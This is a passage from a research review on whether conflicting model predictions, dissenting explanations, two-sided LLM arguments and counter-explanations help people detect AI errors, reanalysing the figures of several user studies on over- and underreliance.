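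By contrast, there is direct evidence that disagreement between models' predictions helps to identify errors:

- *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) compares two ways of predicting when a language model will fail on mathematical problems. Disagreement with a second model scored 0.773 on one set of problems, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.718. On another set the scores were 0.851 and 0.817.
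- *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) uses predictions to choose laboratory experiments in a search for enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase gene activity. Skipping the 20 per cent of experiments with the most disagreement improved the hit rate by 10.7 per cent, compared with skipping those in which the model had the least confidence.

Both studies test whether disagreement is a better warning of a wrong prediction than the model's own uncertainty. The same test should apply to conflicts between explanation methods, because a confidence score is simpler to display than a second explanation. Researchers could run this test without participants by applying both methods to every case in a labelled test set, then comparing how often the methods conflict on right and wrong predictions with similar confidence scores.

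Any finding about whether conflicts help users spot wrong predictions would apply only to the model and explanation methods tested. If the consensus training proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* reduced disagreement for right and wrong predictions alike, users would see fewer conflicts but learn no more about which predictions to reject.

### What the user can fall back on

A user who doubts a prediction may decide alone, ask someone else or look for more information. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the alternative is in cases where the explanations conflict.

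On the hotel reviews, people working alone are right at most 62 per cent of the time, according to an earlier study that Reingold and colleagues cite. Suppose a person with that accuracy follows the model unless there is a conflict, and otherwise decides alone:

| Signal | Share of cases the person decides | Accuracy from always following the model | Accuracy from deciding alone after the signal |
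|---|---|---|---|
| Two methods conflict, as in the illustration | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| A second model disagrees, with $\lambda=0$ | 9% | 88% | 90% |

Having the person take over when the explanation methods conflict is harmful here, because the model is right in 85 per cent of those cases. It helps slightly when a second model gives a different answer, since the first model is then right only 45 per cent of the time. Even this small gain assumes that people judge the disputed reviews as accurately as the others, and the disputed ones may be harder.

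A more careful user would weigh the conflict together with an independent opinion. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the user disagrees with a model that is right 87 per cent of the time. If the user is right 62 per cent of the time, the chance that the model is wrong is 20 per cent by Bayes' rule, and the conflict in the illustration raises it to 23 per cent. If the user is right 85 per cent of the time, the same conflict raises it from 46 to just over 50 per cent. These figures assume that the user's mistakes are unrelated to the model's mistakes and to the conflict. Under that assumption, a signal this weak should change a user's decision only if the user is almost as accurate as the model.

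When equally good models give conflicting predictions, most people want a human expert to decide. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 358 US adults. Each read about one use of AI, such as tumour detection or tax audits, and rated its fairness. They then learned that a second model agreed with human experts as often as the first but sometimes disagreed with the first, and rated the system again.

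The average fairness rating did not change significantly ($p=0.703$). On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of how fair the outcomes were fell by 0.122, and ratings of how appropriate using the system was rose by 0.131. People who learn that a prediction is partly arbitrary may therefore still find the model acceptable to use. The respondents judged the system from a description, as people such decisions might affect, so the survey doesn't measure how a loan officer would treat a disputed prediction.

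Meyer and colleagues also asked participants to choose repeatedly between two ways of handling disagreements between the models. Some of the options carried a small extra cost. Participants chose a human expert in 79.5 per cent of the pairs that offered one, and a random decision in 27.9 per cent of those that offered one. They preferred an expert more strongly when the stakes were high.

That preference doesn't show that experts would decide the disputed cases more accurately, and there could be many such cases. Meyer and colleagues cite estimates that, for defendants in the COMPAS dataset, about equally good linear models can give conflicting predictions in 44 per cent of cases, and decision trees in 69 per cent. A court that referred every such case to a person would use the model's prediction in 56 per cent of cases with linear models and 31 per cent with decision trees.

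## The experiment on dissenting explanations

A second model's opposite prediction is a much better warning of error than a conflict between two explanation methods, so showing it to users might help them reject wrong predictions. Reingold and colleagues tested this idea on people judging hotel reviews. They regard an explanation as an argument for a prediction rather than proof of it, and compare the user to a judge who should hear both sides.

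Let $f$ and $g$ be two classifiers trained on the same data, and let $e(x,f)$ be an explanation of $f$'s prediction for a case $x$. Then

$$e(x,g)\ \text{is a dissenting explanation for}\ e(x,f)\quad\text{if}\quad f(x)\neq g(x)$$

The definition allows any explanation method and any type of model, but the two models must make opposite predictions. A SHAP chart and a LIME chart that conflict over the same loan refusal are not dissenting explanations, because both explain $f(x)$. An explanation of a second model that also refuses the loan, but for different reasons, doesn't count either.

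### Reviews, models and conditions

The dataset contains 1,600 one-paragraph reviews of Chicago hotels. Half are genuine, and the other half were written by crowd workers who had seen only the hotel's name and website. Reingold and colleagues wanted a task with an objectively right answer, on which the model is better than people but imperfect. They also wanted explanations to be easy to follow without proving the answer. Those requirements ruled out mazes, because a route to the exit proves the answer, and loan defaults, because one of two applicants with identical features may repay while the other defaults.

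The model whose predictions everyone saw, $f$, was a linear support vector machine, which adds up a weight for each word in the review. The second model, $g$, was a small neural network. LIME selected the 15 most important words for each model. Reingold and colleagues compared LIME's words for $f$ with the top words by true weight, which are known because $f$ is linear, and found a 56 per cent overlap. If this is the Jaccard index they use elsewhere, about 11 of the 15 words matched.

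All 20 reviews in the experiment came from the 32 test reviews on which the models disagreed, and $f$ was wrong about 8 of the 20. Participants saw each review together with $f$'s prediction and made one decision. There were four conditions:

| Condition | What participants saw besides $f$'s prediction |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | nothing |
| One explanation | the words that favoured $f$'s prediction |
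| Dissent | those same words, then $g$'s opposite prediction and the words that favoured it |
| Both kinds of words | $f$'s words for "real" in one colour and its words for "deceptive" in another |

Reingold and colleagues registered the study in advance and used a pilot to choose the sample size. After excluding people who failed more than one of three attention checks, they had 178 participants, about 45 per condition. They warned all participants that the AI could be wrong and gave them tips for spotting fake reviews. Participants earned $3.50, plus $1 if they got more than half the reviews right. Following $f$ every time would have given them 12 right answers and the bonus, so participants had little financial reason to look for its mistakes.

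### Overreliance, accuracy and trust

Overreliance differed across the four conditions ($p=0.007$). The published paper shows the group averages only in charts, but Reingold and colleagues gave some of the figures in the first version, from 2023. People followed 60.6 per cent of the wrong predictions when they saw one explanation, 59.5 per cent when they saw both kinds of words and 49.1 per cent when they saw a dissenting explanation. Overreliance was significantly lower with a dissenting explanation than with one explanation ($p<0.001$ in the published version) or with both kinds of words ($p=0.009$).

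Accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions, at 59.3 per cent with one explanation and 57.6 per cent with dissenting explanations. Stated trust was lowest with dissenting explanations, and many participants in that group commented that they distrusted the AI's suggestions. A few followed whichever prediction had more highlighted words, which is a poor way to tell real reviews from fake ones.

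Reingold and colleagues had also expected people to agree with wrong predictions more often when they saw one explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. The results did not support this. Because this was the first premise of the argument for showing conflicting explanations, the benefit of dissent can't simply be that it undoes harm done by a single explanation. Dissent may instead have weakened the influence of the prediction itself.

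The condition with both kinds of words shows that evidence on both sides isn't enough if it all comes from one model. Reingold and colleagues take this as a sign that dissent did more than add information or mental effort. But the dissent group also read a statement that another model predicted the opposite. No group saw that statement without the highlighted words, so the statement alone could have produced the whole effect. In the first version of the paper, Reingold and colleagues acknowledge that the framing, rather than the choice of words, might be the cause.

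### The right predictions people rejected

Reingold and colleagues argue that if people had only become more likely to reject right predictions, overall accuracy would have dropped. Since it didn't drop significantly, they suggest that dissent may help people calibrate their trust. This argument rules out a large rise in underreliance with no fall in overreliance, but not a rise that offsets the fall's effect on accuracy. When there are two possible answers, the accuracy formula given earlier implies that underreliance must rise if overreliance falls and accuracy stays the same.

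They don't report underreliance, but it can be calculated from the averages in the first version:

| Average per participant | One explanation | Dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions followed, out of 8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Right predictions followed, out of 12 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| Correct decisions, out of 20 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| Overreliance | 61% | 49% |
| Underreliance | 27% | 38% |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 0.33 | 0.33 |

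People who saw dissenting explanations rejected on average 0.9 more wrong predictions and 1.3 more right ones. Their sensitivity, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was the same as without dissent, which suggests that dissent only made them warier of the model's predictions in general. The sensitivity figures are approximate because they are calculated from group averages, and the individual decisions would allow a better estimate.

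Dissenting explanations may have reduced accuracy, even though the difference was not significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change, calculated from the standard errors in the first version, runs from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 2.5.

After the main experiment, Reingold and colleagues asked 45 other people to judge the same reviews without a model. They were right 61 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the accuracy of any group that had a model. Their answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.115 with $f$'s predictions, compared with 0.34 for people who saw one explanation. People who saw a dissenting explanation agreed with $f$ about as often as those who had no model, and these two groups differed significantly on only one of the 20 reviews.

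Reingold and colleagues conclude that dissent teaches people not to overrely on the model and to follow their own intuition more. The result can also be described as dissent cancelling the model's influence. If chance agreement was about 50 per cent, the unaided group gave the same answer as $f$ on roughly 64 per cent of its correct predictions and 43 per cent of its incorrect ones. With dissent, the figures were 62 and 49 per cent, so people who saw two models and two explanations did no better than people who saw none.

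### Reviews on which the models always disagree

Every review in the dissent condition came with a dissenting explanation, so the presence of one could not show which predictions were wrong. Only the highlighted words could help, and the unchanged sensitivity suggests that people could not use them to tell which model was right.

In ordinary use the two models would disagree on about a tenth of reviews, and a user could learn to take more care with those. Dissent can be a strong signal, and in the previous section's calculation it raised the chance of error from 12 to 55 per cent. Participants in the experiment did not have this signal, so the results may underestimate the effect dissent can have. A test that mixed disputed and undisputed reviews would show whether people use the signal.

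The choice of reviews also affects how to judge the 40 per cent error rate. It is about three times $f$'s usual rate, but a natural dissent appears only on disputed reviews, so what matters is how often $f$ is right about those. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, dissent would improve their accuracy only where $f$ was right less than about 52 per cent of the time:

| How often $f$ is right on disputed reviews | Change in accuracy with dissent |
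|---|---|
| 45% | +1.6 points |
| 60%, as in the experiment | −1.7 points |
| 75% | −5.0 points |
| 90% | −8.3 points |

The paper's figures leave it unclear which row describes these two models. Reingold and colleagues give accuracies of 87 per cent for $f$ and 79 per cent for $g$. On a test set of 320 reviews, $f$ would then be right about 26 more reviews than $g$. Exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree, so $f$ would be right on 29 of the 32 disputed reviews. It would be wrong on the other 3, but participants saw 8 disputed reviews on which $f$ was wrong.

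The figures therefore can't all describe the same test set. If $f$ was wrong on at least 8 of the 32, the two accuracies could differ by at most 5 percentage points. $g$ may have scored above 79 per cent on these reviews, since similar networks in the paper's other experiments reached 86 to 89 per cent. Reingold and colleagues say they aimed for an even balance of right and wrong predictions but used 12 right and 8 wrong, which may mean that only 8 errors were available. In that case $f$ was right on 75 per cent of the disputed reviews, and showing dissent on all of them would have made people less accurate.

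The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between conditions, because everyone judged the same reviews.

### Training a model to disagree

Two accurate models can't disagree very often. Each disagreement on a two-answer task is an error by one of them, so the share of disagreements can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Reingold and colleagues tried two ways to get more dissent out of a second model without losing much accuracy. The first, regularisation, adds a term to the training objective that rewards $g$ for matching the reverse of $f$'s prediction, $\bar f(x_i)$:

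$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(g(x_i),y_i\bigr)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(g(x_i),\bar f(x_i)\bigr)$$

Here $y_i$ is the true answer, $\ell$ is the loss for a wrong or uncertain prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push to disagree. The second method, reweighting, leaves the target alone and gives more weight to training cases that $f$ got wrong:

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell\bigl(g(x_i),y_i\bigr),\qquad w_i=1+\lambda\,\mathbb 1\bigl[f(x_i)\neq y_i\bigr]$$

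If the loss counts errors, the two methods are closely related. Regularisation then gives a weight of $1+\lambda$ to cases $f$ got wrong and $1-\lambda$ to cases it got right. At $\lambda=1$ the cases $f$ got right have no weight, and above that getting them wrong lowers $g$'s loss. This may be why Reingold and colleagues found training unstable at such values.

They tested both methods on the hotel reviews with a reference model that made 38 errors. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, assuming 320 test reviews:

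| Method | $\lambda$ | Accuracy of $g$ | Reviews with a dissent | Of those, $f$ is wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularisation | 0 | 88.9% | 28 | 15 (55%) |
| Regularisation | 0.5 | 80.7% | 53 | 14 (26%) |
| Reweighting | 0 | 85.9% | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| Reweighting | 50 | 82.6% | 48 | 15 (32%) |

Regularisation nearly doubled the number of dissents but caught no more errors, so all the additional dissents were false alarms. Reweighting did somewhat better, catching about 4 more errors with 20 more dissents. In both cases, dissents became more common but each was less likely to indicate an error, and a user who was equally wary at each one would reject more correct predictions.

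On census data from Hawaii, where the models predict income, a strong push had more drastic effects. With reweighting at $\lambda=5$, $g$ disagreed with $f$ on 56 per cent of cases and was only 56 per cent accurate. Without any push, $g$ was about 75 per cent accurate and disagreed with $f$ on only 6 per cent of cases, so $f$ could have been at most about 82 per cent accurate. The supplement's figure of 88 per cent for $f$ therefore can't be right.

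### Dissent for any chosen case

Even ten models trained to disagree with $f$ produced a dissent for only about 28 per cent of the hotel reviews. Reingold and colleagues therefore also looked for ways to reverse the prediction for one chosen review. One is to add that review to the training data with the opposite label, as described earlier. The fewer other reviews there are, the more influence it has:

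| Training reviews | Prediction reversed | Accuracy of the new model | Overlap with $f$'s top words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 54% | 88.0% | 0.76 |
| 640 | 72% | 88.9% | 0.46 |
| 160 | 99% | 78.0% | 0.28 |
| 80 | 100% | 67.5% | 0.23 |

The other way is to take a trained neural network and keep training it on that single review until its prediction flips. This took fewer than 5 steps for about 20 per cent of reviews and more than 20 steps for 22 per cent. The network's accuracy on other reviews was 90 per cent after the shortest retraining and 87 per cent after the longest, so it was still a good model by the usual standard.

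However, its explanation changed little. The top words before and after retraining overlapped by 0.95 on average for reviews that flipped within 5 steps, and still by 0.78 for those that took more than 20. The words that support the new prediction are therefore probably much the same as those that counted against the old one. A user would see nearly the same evidence as in the condition with both kinds of words, which did not noticeably lower overreliance compared with a single explanation. If such a dissent did make people warier, it would probably be because they were told that another model disagrees.

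That announcement is misleading when developers can arrange a disagreement for almost any case. A user would reasonably take it to mean that an independently trained model had classified the review the opposite way. The number of steps needed to flip a prediction might still be informative, because predictions that flip quickly are probably the model's least confident ones. A confidence score would give much the same information more simply.

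The highlighted words might still help, but participants saw words from a separately trained network and couldn't tell when it was right.

### Later studies

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with other reviews or another task. Reingold and colleagues say that a single task can't support general claims about dissent, and recommend a stronger reference model and more examples. Their choice of difficult reviews may explain why no type of explanation raised accuracy. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an earlier experiment on detecting deceptive texts, in which all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. In Reingold and colleagues' experiment, $f$ was no more accurate on the 20 disputed reviews than people working alone, so participants had much less to gain from its advice.

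The closest follow-up, *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), varied whether a dissent appeared. It gave people advice from one, three or five decision trees, each right on 35 of 50 cases. The tasks were to predict a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. For each tree, a language model wrote a short explanation based on the three most important features according to SHAP. Participants decided first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

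About 30 people per task saw three trees. The table compares cases on which all three agreed with cases on which one dissented, and counts the majority's answer as the advice:

| Task | Switched to right advice: unanimous | One dissents | Kept own right answer: unanimous | One dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

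Schemmer and colleagues call these measures relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. On every task, one was much better and the other much worse when there was a dissent. When people had initially disagreed with the majority, their final accuracy was 6 to 9 percentage points lower if one tree dissented. This difference was significant, if at all, only for income.

As on the hotel reviews, overreliance seems to have fallen while underreliance rose, but Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign dissents at random. The trees disagreed on only some cases, and those were probably harder. A careful user should also follow the trees less readily when they disagree, so some of the extra wariness was justified.

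On all three tasks, people became significantly more accurate after seeing two trees agree and one disagree. With five trees, they improved by a similar amount when only one tree disagreed, but they did not improve significantly on their first answers when the trees split three to two.

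## Arguments for and against, and inconsistent outputs

A single system can also present users with a conflict, by giving reasons for and against an answer or by giving several answers that contradict each other. In the hotel-review experiment, a second model's opposing explanation made people warier but no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Most experiments with a single system suggest a similar pattern, although one that showed opposing reasons only at certain moments had better results.

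### Evidence instead of a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that decision-support software need not recommend an answer. The user would pick an option to consider, and the software would set out the evidence for and against it, then do the same for any alternative. For example, a doctor who suspected pneumonia would see which findings favour that diagnosis and which count against it.

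A conventional explanation supports the recommended option and at most adds reasons why the others are worse. A doctor who disagrees with the recommendation learns little about whether an alternative might be right. Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer. Skilled decision-makers use intuition to form a few likely options, then look for evidence for and against each.

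Users can't follow a wrong recommendation if the software doesn't make one, but they can still accept misleading evidence, which is a form of overreliance. Miller bases the proposal on research into how people make decisions and does not test it. He intends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore, so it suits a difficult diagnosis better than content moderation.

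Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with a measure called the weight of evidence. In its basic form, the weight of a piece of evidence $e$ for a hypothesis $h$ is

$$\text{weight}(h:e)=\ln\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \bar h)}$$

where $\bar h$ means that $h$ is false. Suppose 30 per cent of borrowers who default have a past bankruptcy, compared with 10 per cent of those who repay. A bankruptcy then has a weight of $\ln 3$, or 1.10, in favour of default. The absence of one has a weight of $\ln(0.7/0.9)$, or −0.25, which is weak evidence against default.

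Le and colleagues report that people who received such evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. Underreliance was slightly higher than with a recommendation.

### Language models that argue both sides

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers, in five groups of 16, to judge 20 claims each. Half the claims were true, and their writers had designed all of them to be hard to check. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation. Another saw two arguments from ChatGPT, one that the claim was true and one that it was false, with no overall verdict.

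ChatGPT's one-sided explanations reached the right verdict on 78 per cent of the claims. The table shows how often people were right, depending on whether the one-sided explanation for that claim was right:

| What people saw | One-sided explanation right | One-sided explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
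| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Compared with a one-sided explanation, arguments on both sides reduced overreliance from 65 to 44 per cent but raised underreliance from 13 to 27 per cent. Both changes were significant. People in the two-sided group never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so "following" it only means that they gave the same answer.

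Overall accuracy was 74 per cent with one-sided explanations and, judging from the table, about 69 per cent with arguments on both sides. Showing both sides raised accuracy by 21 percentage points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 when ChatGPT was right. Overall accuracy fell because ChatGPT was usually right, and would have risen only if ChatGPT had been right on fewer than 60 per cent of the claims.

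Participants' comments show that in 41.8 per cent of cases they chose the side that seemed more convincing. This can lead people to accept false claims. For example, one claim credited the baseball manager Joe Torre with the third-highest number of wins, when he ranked fifth. ChatGPT's argument for the claim simply stated that he ranked third, and some participants believed it.

In another 26.9 per cent of cases, both arguments supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to make a case for the other side. That failure was a useful clue, but a more capable model might argue either side fluently and so remove the clue.

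Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an argument but probably not solve the problem. They recruited high-school graduates and showed each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI's answer was right for four and wrong for four. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement of the AI's answer. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

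| What people saw with the answer | Underreliance | Overreliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 26% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 32% | 47% | 60% |
| Reasoning trace | 25% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 34% | 51% | 56% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones when they saw arguments for and against in addition to the model's answer than when they saw the answer alone. Summaries of the reasoning trace, which is the text the model generates before its answer, also helped with both, but to a smaller extent. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments helped with both, which contradicts their own figures.

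They also conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces increase "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But that share was highest, at 47 per cent, among people who saw no explanation. It was 44 per cent with one-sided explanations, 42 per cent with traces and 41 per cent with arguments on both sides.

Overreliance was 11 percentage points lower with two-sided arguments than with one-sided explanations. Each group made only about 100 decisions about wrong answers, so a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The result is encouraging but doesn't establish that two-sided arguments reduce overreliance. Participants found the one-sided explanation helpful more often (83 per cent of cases) than the two-sided one (72 per cent).

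Before seeing each answer, participants said how familiar they were with the problem. Their accuracy varied accordingly:

| Familiarity | Answer only | One-sided explanation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 80% | 77% | 62% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47% | 61% | 64% |
| Could not solve it | 47% | 51% | 57% |

Arguments on both sides seem to have helped people who were unsure and hindered those who thought they knew the answer. However, the first row is probably based on very few decisions. For example, 8 correct judgements out of 13 would give the 62 per cent.

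### Counter-explanations at moments of high trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave participants reasons to doubt a prediction only when their trust in the AI was high. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they decided alone, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, made a final decision, learned the right answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

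Graduates answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for artificial patients. One version of the simulated AI stated its confidence accurately and was right 71 per cent of the time. Another, which only the graduates used, was overconfident and right 64 per cent of the time. Each condition had 30 graduates for each version of the AI, or 20 doctors. The reliance figures cover only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first.

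Doctors' trust ratings predicted whether they accepted the AI's diagnoses. They accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

The counter-explanations gave one or two reasons why the prediction might be wrong, without rejecting it altogether. Participants saw them for every problem, for none, or only when their last trust rating was above 8. For those moments of high trust, Srinivasan and Thomason report that selective display had three effects compared with no counter-explanations:

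- Overreliance fell by 10 to 23 per cent.
- The sum of overreliance and underreliance fell by 19 to 36 per cent.
- Accuracy rose by 8 to 20 per cent.

The ranges cover the doctors and the graduates with each AI. Underreliance must also have fallen in at least one of these settings, because the sum of overreliance and underreliance fell by more than overreliance did. Greater wariness alone can't explain this, so people there must have become better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

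Counter-explanations can lower trust, so people whose trust stays above 8 after seeing several of them may differ from those with equally high trust who have seen none. This possible difference weakens a comparison limited to high trust. When Srinivasan and Thomason included every initial disagreement, whatever the level of trust, most results still improved, but by less.

Counter-explanations helped less when people saw them every time. With the overconfident AI, people with high trust who always saw counter-explanations did worse than those who never saw one. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may stop evaluating counter-explanations closely when they always appear.

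Showing people with low trust reasons in favour of the prediction reduced underreliance by 13 to 31 per cent. Showing supporting reasons when trust was low and opposing reasons when it was high gave the best overall accuracy, both for the graduates using the AI whose confidence was accurate and for the doctors.

Srinivasan and Thomason then tried the combination with a real language model, Llama 3.1, on the science questions. Each group had 30 people:

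| Trust before the question | Measure | No intervention | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | Overreliance | 56% | 42% |
| Below 5 | Underreliance | 65% | 44% |
| Above 8 or below 5 | Accuracy | 58% | 68% |

In this test the model answered each question ten times, and its most common answer became the prediction. A counter-explanation could appear only if at least one of the ten attempts had reached the other answer. Seeing one therefore gave users information about the model's uncertainty, whatever reasons the counter-explanation contained.

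### Several answers from one system

A language model can give different answers to the same question. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people see those answers together. The researchers asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave a first answer, then read one, two or three passages generated by a language model. Some passages named the United Kingdom, which was the right answer in the study, and others named Germany.

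The table adds up the study's figures for people whose first answer differed from the one that most of their passages gave. It excludes people who saw one passage for each country, because those pairs had no majority:

| Passages | Switched to the majority's right answer | Switched to the majority's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agree | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
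| Three passages, one of which dissents | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

A dissenting passage made people less likely to switch, but by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. The groups were small and answered a single question, so it's still possible that dissent moderately improves people's ability to tell a right majority from a wrong one.

People who saw inconsistent passages also rated the AI as less capable. When Lee and colleagues controlled for other factors, such as the share of passages that were right, inconsistency improved people's scores on three questions about the passages, but only for those who read two passages rather than three. This may be because readers of three passages can settle a conflict by going with the majority, as some participants did, while readers of two have to compare what the passages say.

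*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* looks at conflict between a system's assessments of different parts of a case. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. A language model gave one verdict based on the photographs, one on the specifications, and one on both. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate verdicts. Half of each group received written explanations.

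The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75 per cent of the time both when the separate verdicts agreed and when they conflicted. Participants therefore could not use agreement to judge whether the combined verdict was right.

In this study, appropriate reliance means the share of decisions that were correct. It was 61.8 per cent for people who saw only the combined verdict and 66.9 per cent for those who also saw the separate verdicts and explanations. The second group did better because it followed the AI more often. Its underreliance was lower (23 per cent, against 32 per cent in the first group), but its overreliance was higher (65 per cent, against 56 per cent). Following every combined verdict would have made 75 per cent of decisions correct.

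The separate verdicts changed behaviour only when they agreed:

| Separate verdicts | Measure | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Underreliance | 29% | 20% |
| Agree | Overreliance | 63% | 75% |
| Conflict | Underreliance | 31% | 31% |
| Conflict | Overreliance | 54% | 53% |

People apparently ignored conflict between the verdicts and took agreement as confirmation, even though both verdicts came from the same model. The separate verdicts did not significantly change the share of correct decisions ($p=0.074$). The finding about conflict is tentative because it rests on only eight cars for which the verdicts conflicted and the AI was wrong.

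### Why the results differ

Group averages from four of these experiments give rough estimates of sensitivity ($d'$), the measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones:

| Experiment | Comparison | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | One-sided explanation, then both sides | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Palod and colleagues | One-sided explanation, then both sides | 0.44 | 0.54 |
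| Lee and colleagues | Passages agree, then one dissents | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Conflicting verdicts hidden, then shown | 0.39 | 0.42 |

"Before" and "after" refer to different groups of people. None of these changes is large enough to distinguish from chance. In the two studies with clear effects on reliance, people mainly became warier. Srinivasan and Thomason's selective counter-explanations seem to be the exception, and Le and colleagues also report better decisions. Four conditions might explain the differences.

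Seeing arguments for both answers helps users only if the argument for the right answer tends to be recognisably better. In the fact-checking study, people often chose correctly because the argument for the wrong answer contained factual errors or bad reasoning. Lee and colleagues removed most such clues by editing their passages to have the same structure and similar details, with different institutions to match each country. It is therefore unsurprising that a dissenting passage reduced switching to right and wrong answers equally.

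This suggests that developers should not polish the weaker argument to match the stronger one. If a model can't produce a good argument against its answer, the software could display a notice to that effect instead of a poor argument in confident prose. Developers could first use cases with known answers to test whether readers can tell which side is right.

Asking people to decide first doesn't explain the pattern, because participants in Lee and colleagues' study gave a first answer and still discriminated no better. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct comparison. Its 628 participants chose exercises for fictional people, such as a retired woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible.

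One group saw a conventional explanation of the AI's choice. A second saw an explanation of why the AI's choice was better than the one many people would make. A third chose first, and the AI then compared its choice with theirs. A fourth saw the AI's choice compared with a randomly selected exercise, and a fifth had no AI.

The explanations presented two options but argued for only one, so even a wrong recommendation came with an argument for it. Comparing the AI's choice with the choice a person would likely make improved people's own skill at the task more than conventional explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. People felt more competent and more in control when they saw the comparison before making their own decision rather than after, but the timing made no significant difference to accuracy or learning.

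Buçinca and colleagues' results support comparing options before the user commits to one, at least if the aim is to teach. They don't show that this helps people catch the AI's errors. For catching errors, it is more promising to base the timing on how much the user currently trusts the AI, as Srinivasan and Thomason did.

A user who knows nothing about a subject has little basis for choosing between two fluent arguments. In the fact-checking study, people who followed wrong one-sided explanations often said they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. In the used-car study, people who knew more about cars overrode wrong verdicts more often. Palod and colleagues' figures suggest that opposing arguments help most when people have some idea of the answer but aren't sure, and may unsettle people who already know it.

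The doctors who benefited from counter-explanations were knowledgeable, but the published results count only cases in which a doctor had first disagreed with the AI. In those cases, a reason to doubt the AI's diagnosis could support a doubt the doctor already had. When the doctor and the AI are both right, the same kind of reason can only do harm. Software that records the doctor's first decision could show opposing reasons mainly when the two disagree, but it would then miss mistakes they share.

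Counter-explanations may help partly because they slow people down. In an experiment using only the science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason made people with high trust wait ten seconds before their final decision, without showing them a counter-explanation. Inappropriate reliance also fell, and accuracy improved. A pause is simpler to provide than a counter-explanation and can't contain invented facts, so developers should test it as an alternative.

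Giving people more time doesn't help if they have nothing useful to check. In the used-car study, everyone had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds, yet people who saw conflicting verdicts acted no differently. The verdicts showed what the model had concluded from each part of the listing but added no evidence about the car.

The Wikipedia passages in the fact-checking study did contain such evidence. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read them did about as well as those who saw arguments on both sides, and when it was right they did somewhat better, though perhaps by chance. But reading them took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1 minute for a one-sided explanation. For decisions that matter, a short argument on each side with a link to its source would let users check the point where the arguments differ without reading everything. None of these experiments tested that combination.

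### Selective display in practice

Software that shows opposing reasons only when trust is high needs a measure of the user's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants reported their trust after every problem, which would be tiresome at work. The researchers also tried five ways of estimating trust from the AI's record and the user's decisions, but none detected high or low trust with an F1 score above 0.5. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

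Participants also learned the right answer immediately, so their trust could respond to the AI's actual performance. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The officer's trust would depend more on impressions, and a rule based on that trust might not work as well.

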